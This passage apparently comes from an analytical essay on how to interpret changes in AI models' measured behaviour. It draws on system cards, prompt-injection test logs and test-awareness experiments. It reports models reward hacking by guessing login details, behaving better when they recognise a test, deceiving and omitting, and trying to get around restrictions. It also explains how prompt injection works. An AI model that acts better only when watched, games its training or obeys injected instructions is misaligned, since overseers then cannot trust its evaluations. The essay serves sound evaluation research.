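Two measures of the same behavior help most when they are likely to fail in different ways. If the errors of two equally good judges have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores removes only 10% of the error variance. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related criticism that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Both investigators in the main audit were Claude models. The Petri comparison averaged scores from judges made by three developers, which guards better against this problem.

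A model's outward behavior can serve as a check on its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders did not come with more misconduct, and the model made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did. This is some evidence that the speculation had limited consequences. However, Mythos Preview's review pointed out that none of the evaluations specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

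### Logs of what changed

A log of changes to the data, training environments and test settings can reveal causes that no statistical test would identify. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in environments that were not part of the training. Anthropic checked every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future runs. This explanation can be tested, because the cheating should increase only after the faulty environments enter the training.

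A match in timing between a logged change and a jump in behavior is weak evidence that one caused the other if the log is long. If a developer makes ten changes at random points in a run with 20 checkpoints, there is a 42% chance that at least one falls in the same interval between checkpoints as any given jump. The evaluator should use the log to predict which other behaviors would change, then test those.

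Test logs matter just as much. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a file or web page. In July, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 on coding tasks with reasoning switched on. The rate was 2.68% in September, but by then the test included safety filters that hand some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model had a rate of 7.03% in July and produced 57% of the valid responses to requests meant for Opus 5, which probably explains most of the rise.

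Gray Swan, which ran these tests, also found that some runs labeled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. On computer-use tasks, the corrected figure for Opus 5 without reasoning was 3.57%, compared with the 0.39% published in July, though the new filters may also have contributed to the difference. Anyone who read the published figures as a series would have seen a ninefold rise.

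### Earlier models as a reference

Earlier models show how much a behavior normally varies from one release to the next. If k earlier models have an average rate of x and a standard deviation of s, the 95% range for another model is

x ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t is 2.78 for five earlier models and 4.30 for three. Suppose five models had rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 5% and 7% on the same test. Their average is 5.4% and their standard deviation is 1.1 points, so the range runs from about 1.9% to 8.9%. A new model at 8% would be the worst so far but still within the range. With only three earlier models, a new one has to be about five standard deviations from the average to stand out.

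Using the range assumes that the rates have no trend and that the models are comparable. The models differ in both seed and deliberate training changes, so we can't tell from an unusual result which of them caused it. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked significantly more than earlier models about being tested. In July, it found that Opus 5 did so less than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and wrote that the reason was unclear. With one run of each model, chance in training could explain the difference, as could changes in the method.

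### When the model recognizes a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can show a shift that doesn't exist in ordinary use. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, then

measured rate = a × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not.

In ordinary use, the invented model in the table never suspects that it is being tested, so its misbehavior rate there is the rate in the fourth column.

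| Checkpoint | Tests recognized | Rate if recognized | Rate if not recognized | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Later, better at recognizing tests | 60% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Later, really better behaved | 20% | 1% | 3.5% | 3% |

The two later checkpoints have the same measured rate, but one misbehaves far more in ordinary use. The measured rate can also rise without any change in behavior if the evaluator makes the tests more realistic, because the model then recognizes fewer of them as tests. Sampling more responses or training more seeds would only make the estimate of this misleading rate more precise.

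Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 mentioned testing less often than Opus 4.8. Yet when the UK institute asked the models to distinguish real use from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time and Opus 4.8 86%. Answering correctly when asked doesn't prove that a model considers the question unprompted, but fewer mentions don't show that it recognizes tests less often.

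A better check is to include tests that the model can't easily recognize. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests, using 89 real coding sessions for comparison. The model easily identified fully simulated sessions but had much more trouble with tests that continued a real session on a real but isolated computer. If the rate of a behavior changes equally on both kinds of test, the change is unlikely to be caused by the model recognizing tests. However, the tests that continue real sessions consist almost entirely of genuine text and cover only coding.

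Anthropic also tried to directly reduce the model's recognition of testing. It compared the model's internal activity on prompts that did and didn't suggest testing or monitoring, then suppressed the patterns that differed. It tried this in 200 scenarios, chosen partly because they often led the model to mention testing. Suppressing the patterns reduced these mentions and moderately increased misaligned behavior, including deception and important omissions.

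As controls, Anthropic suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This also reduced mentions of testing and increased misalignment, though mostly by less than suppressing the test-related patterns did. Suppression also made the model's output worse. Part of the increase in misalignment therefore came from disturbing the model, and the remainder is only a rough estimate of how much recognizing a test improves its behavior.

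Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem, provided the developer publishes precise rates. For Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that attempts to get around certain restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored internally. The rate could rise tenfold, from 0.0005% to 0.005%, without changing the published figure. Readers could compare rates across models if Anthropic published the number of cases and the number of monitored responses for each.
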